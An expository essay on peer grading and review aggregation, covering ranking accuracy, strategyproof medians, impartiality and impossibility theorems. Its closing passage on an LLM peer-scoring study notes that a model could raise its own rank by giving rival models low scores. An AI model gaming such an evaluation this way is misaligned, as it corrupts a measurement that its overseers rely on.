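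Caragiannis and colleagues asked how much of the order a small k can recover. They prove that the Borda count gets, on average, at least this share of all pairs right:

1 − O(1/k), if no two papers appear together in more than one bundle

1 − O(1/√k), for any other assignment

The O means "up to a constant factor", so the share of wrong pairs shrinks at least as fast as 1/k or 1/√k. Neither guarantee depends on n, so a course with a million students needs no larger bundles than a course with a thousand.

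The idea behind the proof is that large differences in quality overwhelm bad luck. Take two papers whose true positions are a fraction d of the class apart. Each paper meets k(k − 1) opponents, so in a large class the better one should finish ahead by about

k(k − 1) × d points

With k = 6, the expected gap is 15 points for papers half the class apart and 3 points for papers a tenth of the class apart. Luck typically shifts the gap between two middling papers by about 4 points, so the first pair is rarely reversed but the second often is. Caragiannis and colleagues make this precise with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a total is likely to stray from its expected value when no single random event affects it much. If no two papers share more than one bundle, the chance of a reversal is very small once d is well above 1/k. Reversals are then common only between close neighbours,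 which make up a share of order 1/k of all pairs.

The constants are too large for the guarantee to be of any practical use. As the proof states it, the guaranteed share is about 1 − 49/k, which promises nothing until each student ranks 50 papers. Caragiannis and colleagues later called the bound "of theoretical interest only". Their simulations with about 1,000 error-free students are more informative:

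| Papers each student ranks | Pairs in the right order, random assignment | Pairs in the right order, closed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.0% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 84.3% |
| 12 | 96.3% | 87.3% |

Under random assignment, the share of pairs of papers put in the wrong order is close to 0.5/k, about a hundredth of the upper bound in the proof. In closed groups, the same k students all rank the same k papers. No ranking compares papers from different groups, so the best paper in a weak group gets as many points as the best paper in a strong one. A teacher who splits the class into fixed groups would lose about ten percentage points of accuracy.

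In *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2016) measured how accurately students rank exam papers. They created papers by combining prepared answers of known quality, and gave six to each of 136 students on a computational complexity course. If one paper in a bundle was better than another on any question, it was at least as good on all the others, so the correct order was beyond dispute. Only 46% of the students put the best paper first, and 52% put the worst paper last. About a quarter placed the third-best paper third, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

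The researchers then simulated a class of 10,000 students with these error rates. The Borda count put 79.6% of pairs in the right order, compared with 92.0% for perfect reviewers. They also searched a much larger family of rules for the one best suited to these particular errors, which ordered 80.0% of pairs correctly. A better way of combining the rankings would therefore gain almost nothing here, since the students' judgement is the limiting factor. For pairs that included a paper from the top tenth of the class, where accuracy probably matters most, the Borda count was right 87.2% of the time.

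This is good evidence of how well students rank when they have no reason to lie, since the papers were invented and the students received a bonus grade for ranking them. But these students had never ranked exam papers before. No comparison group scored the same papers, so this experiment also does not test the claim that students rank better than they score.

Small classes have a further problem, because a few reviews of each paper cannot average out chance. *Intra-group Ranking in Peer Assessment* simulates classes of about 20 to 50 students and finds that accuracy is limited even when reviewers are perfect. The benefit of extra reviews tails off at around nine, and students in the middle of the class are the most likely to be ranked wrongly. It concludes that teachers should use rankings to pick out the unusually strong and weak submissions, and spend their own marking time on the rest.

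### Five years of rankings at ALMA

ALMA has collected far more rankings than any of these classes. Its reviewers assigned 80,814 individual ranks between 2021 and 2025, with no ties allowed. Its earlier panels gave scores, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether experts agree more when they rank.

Reviewers do not seem to agree more often when they rank proposals than when they score them. Carpenter and Corvillón took pairs of proposals that the same two reviewers had both read, and counted how often the reviewers put them in the same order. Under ALMA's ranking system they did so 56–57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Panel members' scores agreed about equally often before the panel met. Discussion raised that figure to between 63% and 71%, but ALMA's reviewers no longer discuss the proposals. Under the ranking system, about 26% of proposals received both the best rank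 (1) and the worst (10) from different reviewers.

Carpenter and Corvillón also converted the old panel scores into simulated rankings of ten proposals. The typical spread in a proposal's ranks was nearly the same in the simulation (2.59 places) as in the real rankings (2.63 places).

This does not settle the matter, because too much else changed at the same time. In 2021 ALMA also began hiding investigators' names from reviewers, which Carpenter and Corvillón say makes it impossible to isolate the effect of either change. The panels had consisted mostly of senior researchers, whereas the new reviewers include graduate students and each read far fewer proposals.

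Anonymity may have hidden a benefit of ranking. If panel members used to agree partly because they recognised the same well-known names, removing the names would lower agreement, and better reports from ranking could have offset the drop. There is some evidence that names mattered. Investigators who had applied in every round did worse in 2019, when ALMA first shuffled the list of team members, two years before it introduced rankings for most proposals.

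Rankings do suit ALMA for practical reasons. When panel members each scored about 100 proposals, the observatory could rescale everyone's scores to the same average and spread. Ten scores give a much less reliable estimate of a reviewer's harshness, and a ranking needs no such estimate. ALMA also wants a ranked list at the end, so unlike most teachers, it has no use for absolute grades.

### What a ranking leaves out

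In the five-student example, B ranked A's work first, D's second and E's third, while C ranked A's first, B's second and E's third. B had given D's work a 4 and C had given B's work a 7, but the Borda count awards one point to each because both came second out of three. A ranking of three papers contains no information about whether all three are good. If every submission in the class had been two points better, the rankings would have been the same.

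That is a serious limitation for a course with a pass mark. Caragiannis and colleagues suggest that an online course could certify that a student finished in, say, the top 10% of 33,000 students. An employer might find this useful, but some students will be in the bottom 10% even if the whole class has mastered the material. Raman and Joachims also treat a student's percentile as the grade, and note that a teacher can convert it to a letter grade by grading on a curve.

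A teacher who adopts rankings to discourage strategic marking, and then grades on a curve, may give students their first reason to mark strategically. Student B, who cares only about B's own grade, had no reason to mark A down until the teacher offered a prize or graded on a curve. The teacher could instead grade a few submissions from different parts of the ranked list and use those grades to set marks for the others, but this takes staff time. Scores also allow some strategyproof rules that have no equivalent for rankings.

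Scores are not automatically reliable as absolute grades, as the generous marking in Raman and Joachims's class shows. A teacher can correct for it by subtracting 0.65 points from everyone, but staff must again mark some work to find that amount. A single number cannot correct a ranking in this way, because a ranking has no absolute level to adjust.

A strict ranking can also include invented differences, because a reviewer who sees no difference between two essays must still place one above the other. The ranking doesn't show an aggregation rule which differences are invented and which are obvious. With scores, the reviewer can give both essays a 7.

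Scores can never be worse than rankings if people answer equally carefully whichever they are asked for, because anyone who has the scores can work out the ranking and ignore the rest. Wang and Shah acknowledge that this condition may not hold in quick paid tasks online, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings and comparisons are often faster. They confine their argument to settings such as peer review, where people spend real time on each piece of work. The remaining question is whether the numbers themselves are useful when we know nothing about the scales behind them.

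### Using scores when nobody knows the scales

Wang and Shah prove that scores can contain useful information beyond the ranking they give, even without assumptions about how reviewers use the scale. Researchers had widely believed that this was impossible. The smallest case that Wang and Shah consider contains the main idea.

When two papers are randomly divided between two reviewers, one each, rankings are useless because neither reviewer has anything to compare. A rule that uses only rankings can do no better than pick the better paper half the time.

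Now suppose the reviewers give scores, and the two papers deserve a 4 and a 7. A harsh reviewer would give them 1 and 5, and a generous reviewer would give them 6 and 8. The organiser knows none of this and sees only one score from each reviewer. Always choosing the paper with the higher score doesn't help, because the generous reviewer's paper always wins but is the better one only half the time.

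Wang and Shah's rule chooses the paper with the higher score with a probability that depends on the gap between the scores:

P(choose the higher score) = (1 + w(gap)) / 2

The function w can be any that starts at 0 or above, rises with the gap and stays below 1, such as w(gap) = gap / (1 + gap). With that choice, the two possible assignments work out as follows:

| Who reads the better paper | Better paper's score | Weaker paper's score | Gap | Chance of choosing the better paper |
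|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous reviewer | 8 | 1 | 7 | 93.75% |
| Harsh reviewer | 5 | 6 | 1 | 25% |

Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule is right 59.4% of the time.

The higher score is misleading in the second row, but the gap there is smaller, so the rule relies on it less. This is no accident of the numbers. Write f₁ and f₂ for the two reviewers' scales, x for the quality of the better paper and y for the quality of the weaker one. Both reviewers would give the better paper a higher score, so

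f₁(x) + f₂(x) > f₁(y) + f₂(y)

and moving one term to each side gives

f₁(x) − f₂(y) > f₁(y) − f₂(x)

The left side is reviewer 1's lead over reviewer 2 when reviewer 1 has the better paper, and the right side is the same lead when reviewer 1 has the weaker paper. The lead is always larger in the first case, whatever the reviewers' scales. Because w rises with the gap, reviewer 1's paper is more likely to win when it is the better one than when it is the weaker one, so the overall chance of a correct choice is above one half.

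The lottery is essential because no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat the coin. Choosing the higher score does no better than the coin when one reviewer always scores higher, as above. Any other fixed rule must choose the lower score for some pair of scores, say 3 and 6, under at least one of the two assignments. If both reviewers would give the weaker paper 3 and the better one 6, the rule is wrong whenever that assignment comes up, which is half the time, so it does no better than the coin either. A lottery can choose either paper, so no combination of scales makes it certain to be wrong.

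The result also holds with more reviewers, and with noisy scores if the noise has the same distribution for everyone. Under the same worst-case standard, neither the mean nor the median is guaranteed to beat a coin flip, however many people score each paper. For example, if one reviewer's scores are far above all the others, the mean always favours whichever paper that reviewer read.

Wang and Shah also build a rule for ranking many papers. It starts with an order that agrees with everybody's rankings, finds pairs of neighbouring papers whose order the rankings don't determine, and uses the lottery on their scores to decide whether to swap them. If every order is equally likely to be the true one before grading, this rule gets the complete order right more often than any rule that uses only the rankings.

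#### How large the gain is

The theorem guarantees an improvement but doesn't set a minimum size for it. In one of Wang and Shah's experiments, each paper's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, and one of the two reviewers adds 1 to every score. With the same w as above, the rule is right about 54.5% of the time. If the biased reviewer adds 10 instead, the figure drops to 50.1%, because both gaps are so large that the rule treats them almost identically.

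Protecting against bad scales also reduces accuracy when the scales are good. If both reviewers report the true quality, choosing the higher score is always right, while the lottery is right only 61% of the time. An organiser who thinks reviewers are roughly calibrated would be foolish to use it on every decision. Wang and Shah recommend that conferences randomise only decisions on papers near the border of acceptance, where small differences in score may only reflect which reviewers each paper was assigned.

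In the five-student example, C's and D's rankings leave A and B tied. Two scores remain, each from a student who read only one of the tied submissions. B gave A's work a 9, and E gave B's work an 8. Because the gap is 1, the lottery would give A the prize with 75% probability. This is a reasonable use of weak evidence, but the teacher might find it awkward to explain to the loser.

#### Whether it survives strategic reviewers

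Wang and Shah let an adversary choose the reviewers' scales, but this does not protect against dishonest reviewers. The adversary must choose scales that rise with quality, and must do so before the papers are randomly assigned. A competitive reviewer is not bound by either restriction. Wang and Shah list strategic behaviour as an open problem.

In the example of the papers worth 4 and 7, suppose the generous reviewer sees the better paper as a rival and gives it a 0 instead of an 8. If the generous reviewer reads the better paper, it loses 0 to 1. If the harsh reviewer reads it, it loses 5 to 6, as before. The worse paper now gets the higher score in both cases, so the rule chooses the better paper only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

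Misreporting does no damage if the generous reviewer instead takes three points off every score, because the scores still rise with quality and the theorem still applies. In this example the rule even improves, to 87%, because the generous reviewer's scale is now closer to the harsh one's. The theorem therefore covers reviewers who are uniformly harsh, whether by temperament or on purpose, but not a reviewer who singles out a rival.

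### Inflated scores, ties and asking for both

Scores can also fail to separate projects because graders are too generous. Dery collected grades from ten class sessions at Ariel University, where students graded their classmates' project presentations as Outstanding, Very Good, Good, Fair or Needs improvement. Of the 97 projects, 30 had a median grade of Outstanding, 55 had Very Good and 12 had Good. The session with the most projects had twelve, and eight of them tied on Very Good.

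This compression is harder to correct than a high average. If every reviewer adds two points and the scale has room, the order stays the same and the teacher can subtract them later. But once a reviewer has given the top grade to both a good project and a brilliant one, the teacher cannot recover the difference from those grades. The guarantee that scores beat rankings also weakens, because it assumes that better work always scores higher. Wang and Shah note that on a scale with only a few grades, scores may sometimes do no better than rankings.

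The students could still tell the projects apart when somebody asked them to. Dery's system, R2R (short for "rating to ranking"), collects a grade for each project and asks for a comparison only when a student uses the same grade twice. It works like this:

1. The student grades a project after seeing the presentation.
2. If the student has not used that grade before, the project takes its place in the student's ranking and there are no questions.
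3. If the student has used it, the app shows the new project next to the lowest-placed project with that grade and asks which is better.
4. If the new project wins, the app compares it with the next one up, and continues until it loses or runs out of projects with that grade.
5. After the session, R2R orders the projects by median grade and uses the students' rankings to separate projects with the same median, for example with a Borda count.

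The system builds a complete ranking for each student without asking about every pair. With ten projects there are 45 possible comparisons. Depending on the session, students answered an average of 6.5 to 14.6 questions, 62% to 77% fewer than comparing every pair would require.

Dery analysed the reports of 244 students, after excluding 13 who had not graded every project and 31 who had not entered their grades in the order of the presentations. The version with the Borda count left fewer ties than the plain average or any of four established methods for separating equal medians, especially when Dery used only a few students' reports. But its order differed from the plain average's on only 2.6% of pairs, on average.

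Fewer ties help a teacher who has to pick a winner, but they don't necessarily make the results more accurate. Dery did not compare the results with an instructor's grades, so we don't know whether R2R separated the projects correctly. The app also had no button for "equally good", so some comparisons may record differences the students did not see. In a later, shorter account of the study, Dery says that the system significantly reduced grade inflation, but this seems doubtful because the median grades were still high and the comparisons only separated projects with the same median.

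A hybrid can also leave the form unchanged and combine scores and rankings during aggregation. Mi and Yeung (2015) do this in *Probabilistic Graphical Models for Boosting Cardinal and Ordinal Peer Grading in MOOCs*, using the grades predicted by a model of scores as the starting point for a model of rankings.

R2R assumes that students answer the comparison questions truthfully, and Dery leaves strategic answers for future work. Dery chose the median partly because a single extreme score hardly changes it. But when most projects share a median, the Borda count decides most of the order, so the median offers little protection. A student could give a rival's project the same respectable grade as the other projects and then vote against it in every comparison.

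## What "strategyproof" means for a reviewer

Several researchers call the median strategyproof. They are right if reviewers want every grade to match their own opinion, and wrong if reviewers are competing for a prize. Three different properties share the name:

- A rule is strategyproof in grading if no reviewer can bring a final grade closer to their own opinion by misreporting.
- A rule is impartial if no reviewer can change their own result.
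- A rule is truthful for competitive reviewers if someone who wants classmates to do badly still has no reason to misreport.

When a teacher awards absolute grades, the mean and the median are both impartial, but only the median is strategyproof in grading. Neither is truthful for competitive reviewers.

Each property requires honesty to be a dominant strategy, which means that no false report gets the reviewer a better outcome than the true one, whatever the other reviewers do. Some researchers require only that honesty is best when everyone else is honest. Olckers and Walsh give an example in which a, b and c rank one another, and all agree that a is best and c is worst. If a puts b above c, and c puts a above b, those two reports fix b in second place, so b has nothing to gain by lying. But this is no longer guaranteed if a or c lies.

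### Grades that match the reviewer's opinion

Laraki and Varloot (2023), in *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates*, give a precise definition of strategyproofness in grading. Let p be a reviewer's honest score for a submission, g the final grade if the reviewer is honest, and g′ the final grade after any false report. For every submission the reviewer scores, the rule must satisfy

if g > p, then g′ ≥ g

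if g < p, then g′ ≤ g

So when a grade is too high in the reviewer's opinion, misreporting can only leave it there or push it higher.

The mean is not strategyproof. Student A thinks C's work deserves a 7, but D and E each gave it a 6, so if A reports 7, the mean is 6.33. A can raise the mean to exactly 7 by reporting 9 instead.

The median passes. With an odd number of reviewers, there are three cases:

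1. The median is above the reviewer's honest score. Any other report up to the median leaves it unchanged, and a report above it either leaves it unchanged or raises it.
2. The median is below the honest score. By the same reasoning, a false report can only leave it unchanged or lower it.
3. The median equals the honest score, so the reviewer already has the grade they want.

Under the median, C's work gets a 6 whatever A reports, because D and E agree.

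The proof requires only that reviewers have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each reviewer has one ideal grade and, between two grades on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. Reviewers may dislike a grade one point too high more than a grade one point too low, or the reverse.

The usual median, which averages the two middle scores when the number of reviewers is even, is not strategyproof in that case. With scores of 4, 6, 8 and 9, the median is 7, but the reviewer who wants a final grade of 6 can get it by reporting 4 instead of 6. Taking the lower of the two middle scores solves this because the final grade is then always one reviewer's score, so the argument by cases works again.

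### Moulin's phantom votes

The median is one member of a family of strategyproof rules. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out the whole family for n reviewers scoring one submission. If a rule treats all reviewers alike, it is strategyproof in grading exactly when the organiser can write it as

final grade = median(z₁, …, zₙ, α₀, …, αₙ)

The z's are the reviewers' scores. The α's are n + 1 "phantom" votes, numbers that the organiser fixes before seeing any scores. Because the phantoms don't depend on what any reviewer reports, the argument by cases still works when some votes are phantoms.

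Take A's scores of 9, 8 and 7, with phantoms at 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10. In order, the seven numbers are

0, 3.33, 6.67, 7, 8, 9, 10

and the middle one is 7. Other phantoms give other familiar rules:

| Phantoms | Resulting rule | A's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | Ordinary median | 8 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | Lowest score | 7 |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | Highest score | 9 |
| 0, 3.33, 6.67, 10 | Evenly spaced phantoms | 7 |
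| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Everybody gets 5 | 5 |

The last rule is strategyproof but useless. An organiser can avoid such rules by requiring unanimity, so that a submission gets an 8 if everyone gives it an 8. This requires one phantom at the bottom of the scale and another at the top.

No other rule that treats reviewers alike is strategyproof in grading, which is the more surprising half of the theorem. A trimmed mean, for example, fails whenever it averages two or more scores. If the scores are 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2, dropping the highest and the lowest leaves a mean of 7.67. The reviewer who gave the 7 and wants that to be the final grade can get it by reporting 5 instead.

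Moulin also covered rules that give some reviewers more say than others. Laraki and Varloot restate the formula as

final grade = max over groups S of min(α_S, the lowest score from anyone in S)

Each group S of reviewers has a fixed ceiling α_S, and adding members to a group never lowers its ceiling. If all members of a group give a score of at least x, the final grade is at least x or the group's ceiling, whichever is lower. An organiser who trusts one reviewer more can therefore give high ceilings to the groups that include that reviewer, but must choose the ceilings without looking at the scores.

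Jennings (2010), in *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, calls the rule with evenly spaced phantoms the linear median and proves that, within a large class of strategyproof rules, it minimises the influence of a single voter. With three reviewers, one person can move a grade by at most a third of the scale under this rule. Under the ordinary median, if the other two reviewers give 0 and 10, the third can choose any grade.

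Jennings motivates the linear median with a game in which everyone votes strategically. In the five-student example, suppose the teacher used the mean, and B, C and D each tried to move A's grade towards their honest scores of 9, 8 and 7. B and C would report 10, D would report 1, and the mean would be 7. None of them could then bring the grade closer to their honest score by changing their report. The linear median gives A the same 7 from honest scores, so nobody has to work out a false score to report.

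The rule can also leave a grade unchanged when every reviewer raises their score. E's scores of 3, 3 and 4 produce a grade of 3.33, which is one of the phantoms. If all three reviewers raised their scores by 0.2, E's grade would still be 3.33. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki ruled this out by requiring the final grade to rise whenever every score rises. They proved that the only strategyproof rules that meet this requirement are those that always pick the score in a fixed position, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the middle one.

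### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki built a voting method, majority judgment, around the median. Voters grade each candidate on a common scale, often in words such as "Good" or "Poor", and a candidate's final grade is the median, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of grades is even. If candidates have equal medians, the method removes one median grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ.

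In the five-student example, A and B both have a median of 8. Removing an 8 from each leaves A with 7 and 9, and B with 7 and 8. The lower middle score is 7 for both, so the method removes the 7s too. A's remaining 9 is higher than B's remaining 8, so A comes first.

The final grades in majority judgment are strategyproof in grading, but reviewers who care about the ranking can manipulate it. If student B thinks A's work deserves a 9 but gives it a 7, A's median falls to 7 and B wins. The definition of strategyproofness in grading doesn't count this as a gain for B, because it moves A's grade away from B's honest opinion.

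### Reviewers who read only some submissions

Moulin's theorem concerns a single submission that everyone scores. Laraki and Varloot extend it to the case where each reviewer scores only a few of many submissions, as in peer grading. They also have large elections in mind, such as the contest LaPrimaire.org ran to choose a citizen candidate for the 2017 French presidential election. The organisers randomly picked five of the twelve finalists for each voter to grade.

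They first prove that if a reviewer scores two submissions, the score for one cannot affect the grade of the other under any rule that is strategyproof in grading. Otherwise, a reviewer unhappy with one grade could sometimes improve it by changing their score for the other submission. This result rules out most statistical corrections for harsh or careless reviewers. Under PG1, for example, D's score for B's work affects the estimate of D's harshness, which the model uses to correct D's score for A's work.

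Strategyproofness in grading does not restrict how a reviewer's scores affect submissions that the reviewer did not score. Laraki and Varloot use this freedom to reduce the luck involved in drawing harsh or generous reviewers. Their "phantom-proxy" rules, which are strategyproof in this sense, predict the score each absent reviewer would have given, add the predictions to the real scores, and pick the score in a fixed position, such as the median.

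Some grading rules predict the scores a reviewer did not give, and in peer grading these include a score for the reviewer's own submission. Suppose the prediction is the median of the scores the reviewer gave to others. A's work has real scores of 9, 8 and 7. E did not read it and has a predicted score of 6, while A, who may not score it, has a predicted score of 5. The median of all five scores is 7. If A now gives everyone else a 10, A's predicted score becomes 10 and A's grade rises to 8. The organiser can prevent this by leaving out the author's predicted score, which Laraki and Varloot's definition allows, but strategyproofness in grading does not require it.

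### The median in conference reviewing

Conference reviewers often score a paper on criteria such as novelty and technical quality, then give an overall recommendation. They weigh the criteria differently, so a novel paper may be rejected because its few reviewers happen to care more about experiments. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) proposes estimating how the whole community weighs the criteria and replacing each reviewer's recommendation with one computed from those weights.

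They look for the function f, from criteria scores to a recommendation, that minimises the disagreement with all the reviews. If reviewer i gives paper a the criteria scores x and the recommendation y, the disagreement is

L(p, q) = { Σᵢ [ Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|ᵖ ]^(q/p) }^(1/q)

A larger p puts more weight on a reviewer's largest disagreements, and a larger q puts more weight on the reviewers who disagree most overall. To choose p and q, the researchers set three requirements. First, if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, f must give the paper that recommendation too. Second, if one paper's recommendations, sorted from low to high, are at least as good as another's at every position, f must not give it a lower result. Third, no reviewer can pull the results closer to their own recommendations by misreporting them. The researchers prove that only p = q = 1 meets all three requirements.

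They state these requirements for a simplified case in which everyone reads every paper and agrees on its criteria scores. With p = q = 1, the method then gives each paper the lower median of its recommendations. If two of three recommendations are above the current value, raising it by 0.1 shrinks two gaps by 0.1 and widens one by 0.1, so the total gap falls. This continues until the value reaches the median. With p = q = 2, the method gives the mean in the same simplified case, and reviewers can manipulate the mean.

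Noothigattu and colleagues applied their method to 9,197 reviews from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and the papers it selected overlapped by 79.2% with those the conference had accepted. Using the method would have changed about a fifth of the programme, although nobody knows which list was better.

The strategyproofness result is narrower than it may sound to a conference organiser. It applies only to the simplified case and only to lies about the overall recommendation, so a reviewer could still misreport a paper's novelty. It also assumes that reviewers want the community's standards to match their own, which is reasonable for a conscientious reviewer but not for one whose own paper is competing for a place.

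### Impartiality

Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, start from a different motive. In their model, a group must give a prize to one of its members, and everyone cares only about winning, not about who wins otherwise. They call a rule impartial if a person's message never affects whether that person wins. The same idea extends to ranks and grades:

result for i (report r, others' reports) = result for i (report r′, others' reports)

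for every pair of reports r and r′ and whatever the others report.

If reviewers care only about their own results, impartiality and strategyproofness are equivalent. An impartial rule is strategyproof because a reviewer gains nothing by misreporting. If a rule is not impartial, some report r′ sometimes gets a reviewer a better result than another report r. A reviewer whose honest opinion is r would then submit r′ instead, so the rule is not strategyproof. Olckers and Walsh credit the equivalence to Felix Fischer and Max Klimm.

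The mean and the median are impartial for absolute grades if nobody scores their own work. They stop being impartial when the grades are curved or decide a prize, because a reviewer can then overtake a competitor by marking them down. Some rules are impartial even for prizes, for instance those that use only reports from outside each group of participants to judge that group, but they lose some accuracy.

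The equivalence no longer holds if reviewers care about anything besides their own results. An impartial rule might let E help decide between A and B, and if B is E's friend, E has a reason to lie. A student may also care which classmates finish above them. According to Olckers and Walsh, one group of researchers therefore uses a stricter definition, under which reviewers cannot change their own position or who is above and below them.

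Impartiality also gives reviewers no reason to be honest. A reviewer who cares only about their own result is indifferent between a careful report, a random one and a malicious one. Some models therefore assume that people tell the truth when they gain nothing by lying. That may be a fair assumption about lying, but it doesn't explain why a reviewer would make the effort to read carefully.

### Reviewers who want their rivals to do badly

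Suppose student B always wants A's grade to be lower, whatever B thinks of A's work. Fix the other reviewers' reports, and write g(r) for A's grade when B reports r. If B's report matters at all, there are two reports with

g(r′) < g(r)

If B's honest opinion is r, B gains by reporting r′. Honesty can therefore be a dominant strategy for B only if A's grade does not depend on B's report. The same holds for a rule that uses chance if B wants to minimize A's expected grade.

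This argument does not apply to a reviewer who wants accurate grades, because that reviewer wants a high grade for work they think deserves a 9 and a low grade for work they think deserves a 3. Because the reviewer's wishes change with their opinion, the median can keep them honest in both cases. B wants the same thing in either case, so any rule that gives B different outcomes for an honest 9 and an honest 3 tempts B to lie in one of them.

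Under the median, B's best report on A is always 0, since lowering a score never raises a median. If all five students are competitive towards everyone, they all give zeros, and the median produces no information even though it is strategyproof in grading. All five would be honest only under a rule that ignores every report.

An organiser can address this problem in two ways. One is to use B's report only for submissions that B does not regard as rivals, if there are any. The other is to change B's incentives, for example by checking some of B's scores and basing part of B's grade on their accuracy.

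The Borda count is a partial exception because every reviewer has a fixed number of points to hand out. If B minds every classmate's points equally, B has no reason to lie, but B can still lie to lower a single rival's score.

### When reviewers care who wins

An unselfish reviewer may still want to influence who gets a prize. In the five-student example, the Borda count ties A and B with 5 points each. Student C, who cannot win, ranked "A, B, E" and thinks A deserves the prize. If C reports "A, E, B" instead, B loses a point and A wins outright.

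Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem extends beyond the Borda count. Suppose a rule uses people's rankings of three or more candidates to choose a single winner without using chance, and every candidate wins under some set of rankings. Then either the rule is a dictatorship, where one person's favourite always wins, or somebody can sometimes get a winner they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

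With two voters, Ann and Ben, the reason is fairly easy to see. For any fixed ranking by Ann, Ben's menu is the set of candidates he can still make win. A strategyproof rule must give Ben his favourite from the menu, or he would lie to get it. One can also prove that the menu depends only on Ann's stated favourite, x, and always includes x. Suppose it also includes y but not z. If Ben likes z best and y second, y wins. Now suppose Ann likes x best but prefers z to y. She gains by falsely naming z as her favourite, because z wins when both voters put it first. The only menus that prevent such lies are x alone, which makes Ann the dictator, and all the candidates, which makes Ben the dictator.

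This theorem does not apply to the median when preferences are single-peaked, because it assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order. With single-peaked preferences, somebody who wants a 7 will not prefer a 5 to a 6. On a scale from 0 to 10 in whole points, only 1,024 of the 39,916,800 possible orderings of the eleven grades are single-peaked.

An example with the same two voters shows where the proof fails. Let a submission's grade be the median of Ann's score, Ben's score and a phantom at 5. If Ann reports 7, Ben can get any grade from 5 to 7, which is the kind of partial menu that caused trouble before. If Ben wants a 3 and reports it, the grade is 5. Ann could make it 3 by reporting 3 as well, but she wants a 7, so she prefers 5 to 3 and has no reason to lie.

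This escape works only when reviewers care about each grade separately. If the highest median wins a prize, reviewers may care who wins, and their preferences can rank the students in any order. C can then raise A's score from 8 to 9, which lifts A's median to 9 and breaks the tie with B.

Asking for scores instead of rankings does not help a strategyproof rule that picks a winner without using chance. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) give a short argument in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*. Suppose two sets of scores put the candidates in the same order, but one makes A win and the other makes B win. A reviewer who ranks the candidates in that order prefers one of the two winners and will submit whichever scores produce it, honest or not. A strategyproof rule must therefore pick the same winner from both sets, so the distances between scores cannot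 matter.

### Lotteries and Hylland's theorem

Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that the impossibility also holds for lotteries that use scores. Such lotteries had seemed to offer a way round it because they could respond to the strength of people's preferences, for example by giving a compromise candidate a better chance when everyone scores it nearly as high as their favourite.

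Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, restate the theorem with a simpler proof. There are at least three candidates, each voter has a single favourite, and voters may assign any values to the others. Voters compare lotteries by expected value. A rule is unanimous if a candidate whom everyone likes best is certain to win. Every strategyproof and unanimous rule is then a random dictatorship, in which each voter i has a fixed probability βᵢ of choosing the winner:

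P(candidate a wins) = sum of βᵢ over the voters whose favourite is a

One step of the proof was faulty, and Dutta, Peters and Sen replaced it in a 2008 erratum, *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*.

Under a random dictatorship, the teacher draws one student's name and gives the prize to the submission that student scored highest. If all five students are equally likely to be drawn, A and B each win with 40% probability and C with 20%. C can win only because student A read neither of the two leading submissions. The rule is also impartial, since nobody can choose their own work, but a 20% chance of giving the prize to the third-best submission is a serious drawback.

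Dutta and colleagues illustrate the drawback with 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but all rank the same candidate second. Every voter may consider that candidate nearly perfect, yet the candidate has no chance of winning.

Later work leaves few ways around this result. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, notes that even when voters may be indifferent between candidates, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are a weaker kind of random dictatorship. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the result to lotteries whose outcomes are sets of candidates.

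There are exceptions if voters cannot perceive very small differences in value. Dutta and colleagues assume that any two candidates a voter values differently differ in value by at least a fixed amount, and they construct a strategyproof and unanimous rule that is not a random dictatorship. As that amount shrinks towards zero, such rules approach random dictatorships.

Dropping unanimity also allows a rule to use the scores. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, one person prefers a to b and b to c, and the rule chooses between two lotteries on that person's behalf:

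| | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a is far better than b | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| If b is nearly as good as a | 0% | 75% | 25% |

Honesty is best because the rule always picks the lottery the person prefers. If their values are 10, 9 and 0, for example, the second lottery is worth 6.75 and the first only 4.75. How strongly the person prefers each option now affects the result, but their favourite wins at most a quarter of the time, even if they are the only voter. Ehlers and colleagues prove that a strategyproof rule can use only the ranking if the lottery must also change smoothly enough as the values change.

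Hylland's theorem limits rules for people who have opinions about who should win. It does not apply to reviewers who care only about their own chances of winning, for whom any impartial rule is strategyproof. It also does not apply to reviewers with single-peaked preferences over separate grades.

### Banning self-grades

Organisers often ban self-grades to keep a rule fair. This ban is necessary for impartiality when a self-grade would count towards the student's own result, but it is not sufficient.

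Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had twelve language models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. The ranking used 55,440 scores and excluded self-scores, the scores models gave their own answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, peers' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of correct answers, compared with only 0.54 for self-scores, which supports the exclusion. Peers' scores were less reliable on the questions the models had written, where the scores had a correlation of 0.52 with one human judge's ratings.

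Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that the ban does not make their ranking impartial, because a model can improve its rank by giving competitors low scores. Each model's result is the average of eleven judges' scores, so one judge who gave a rival 1 instead of 8 on every question would lower that rival's average by 0.64 points.

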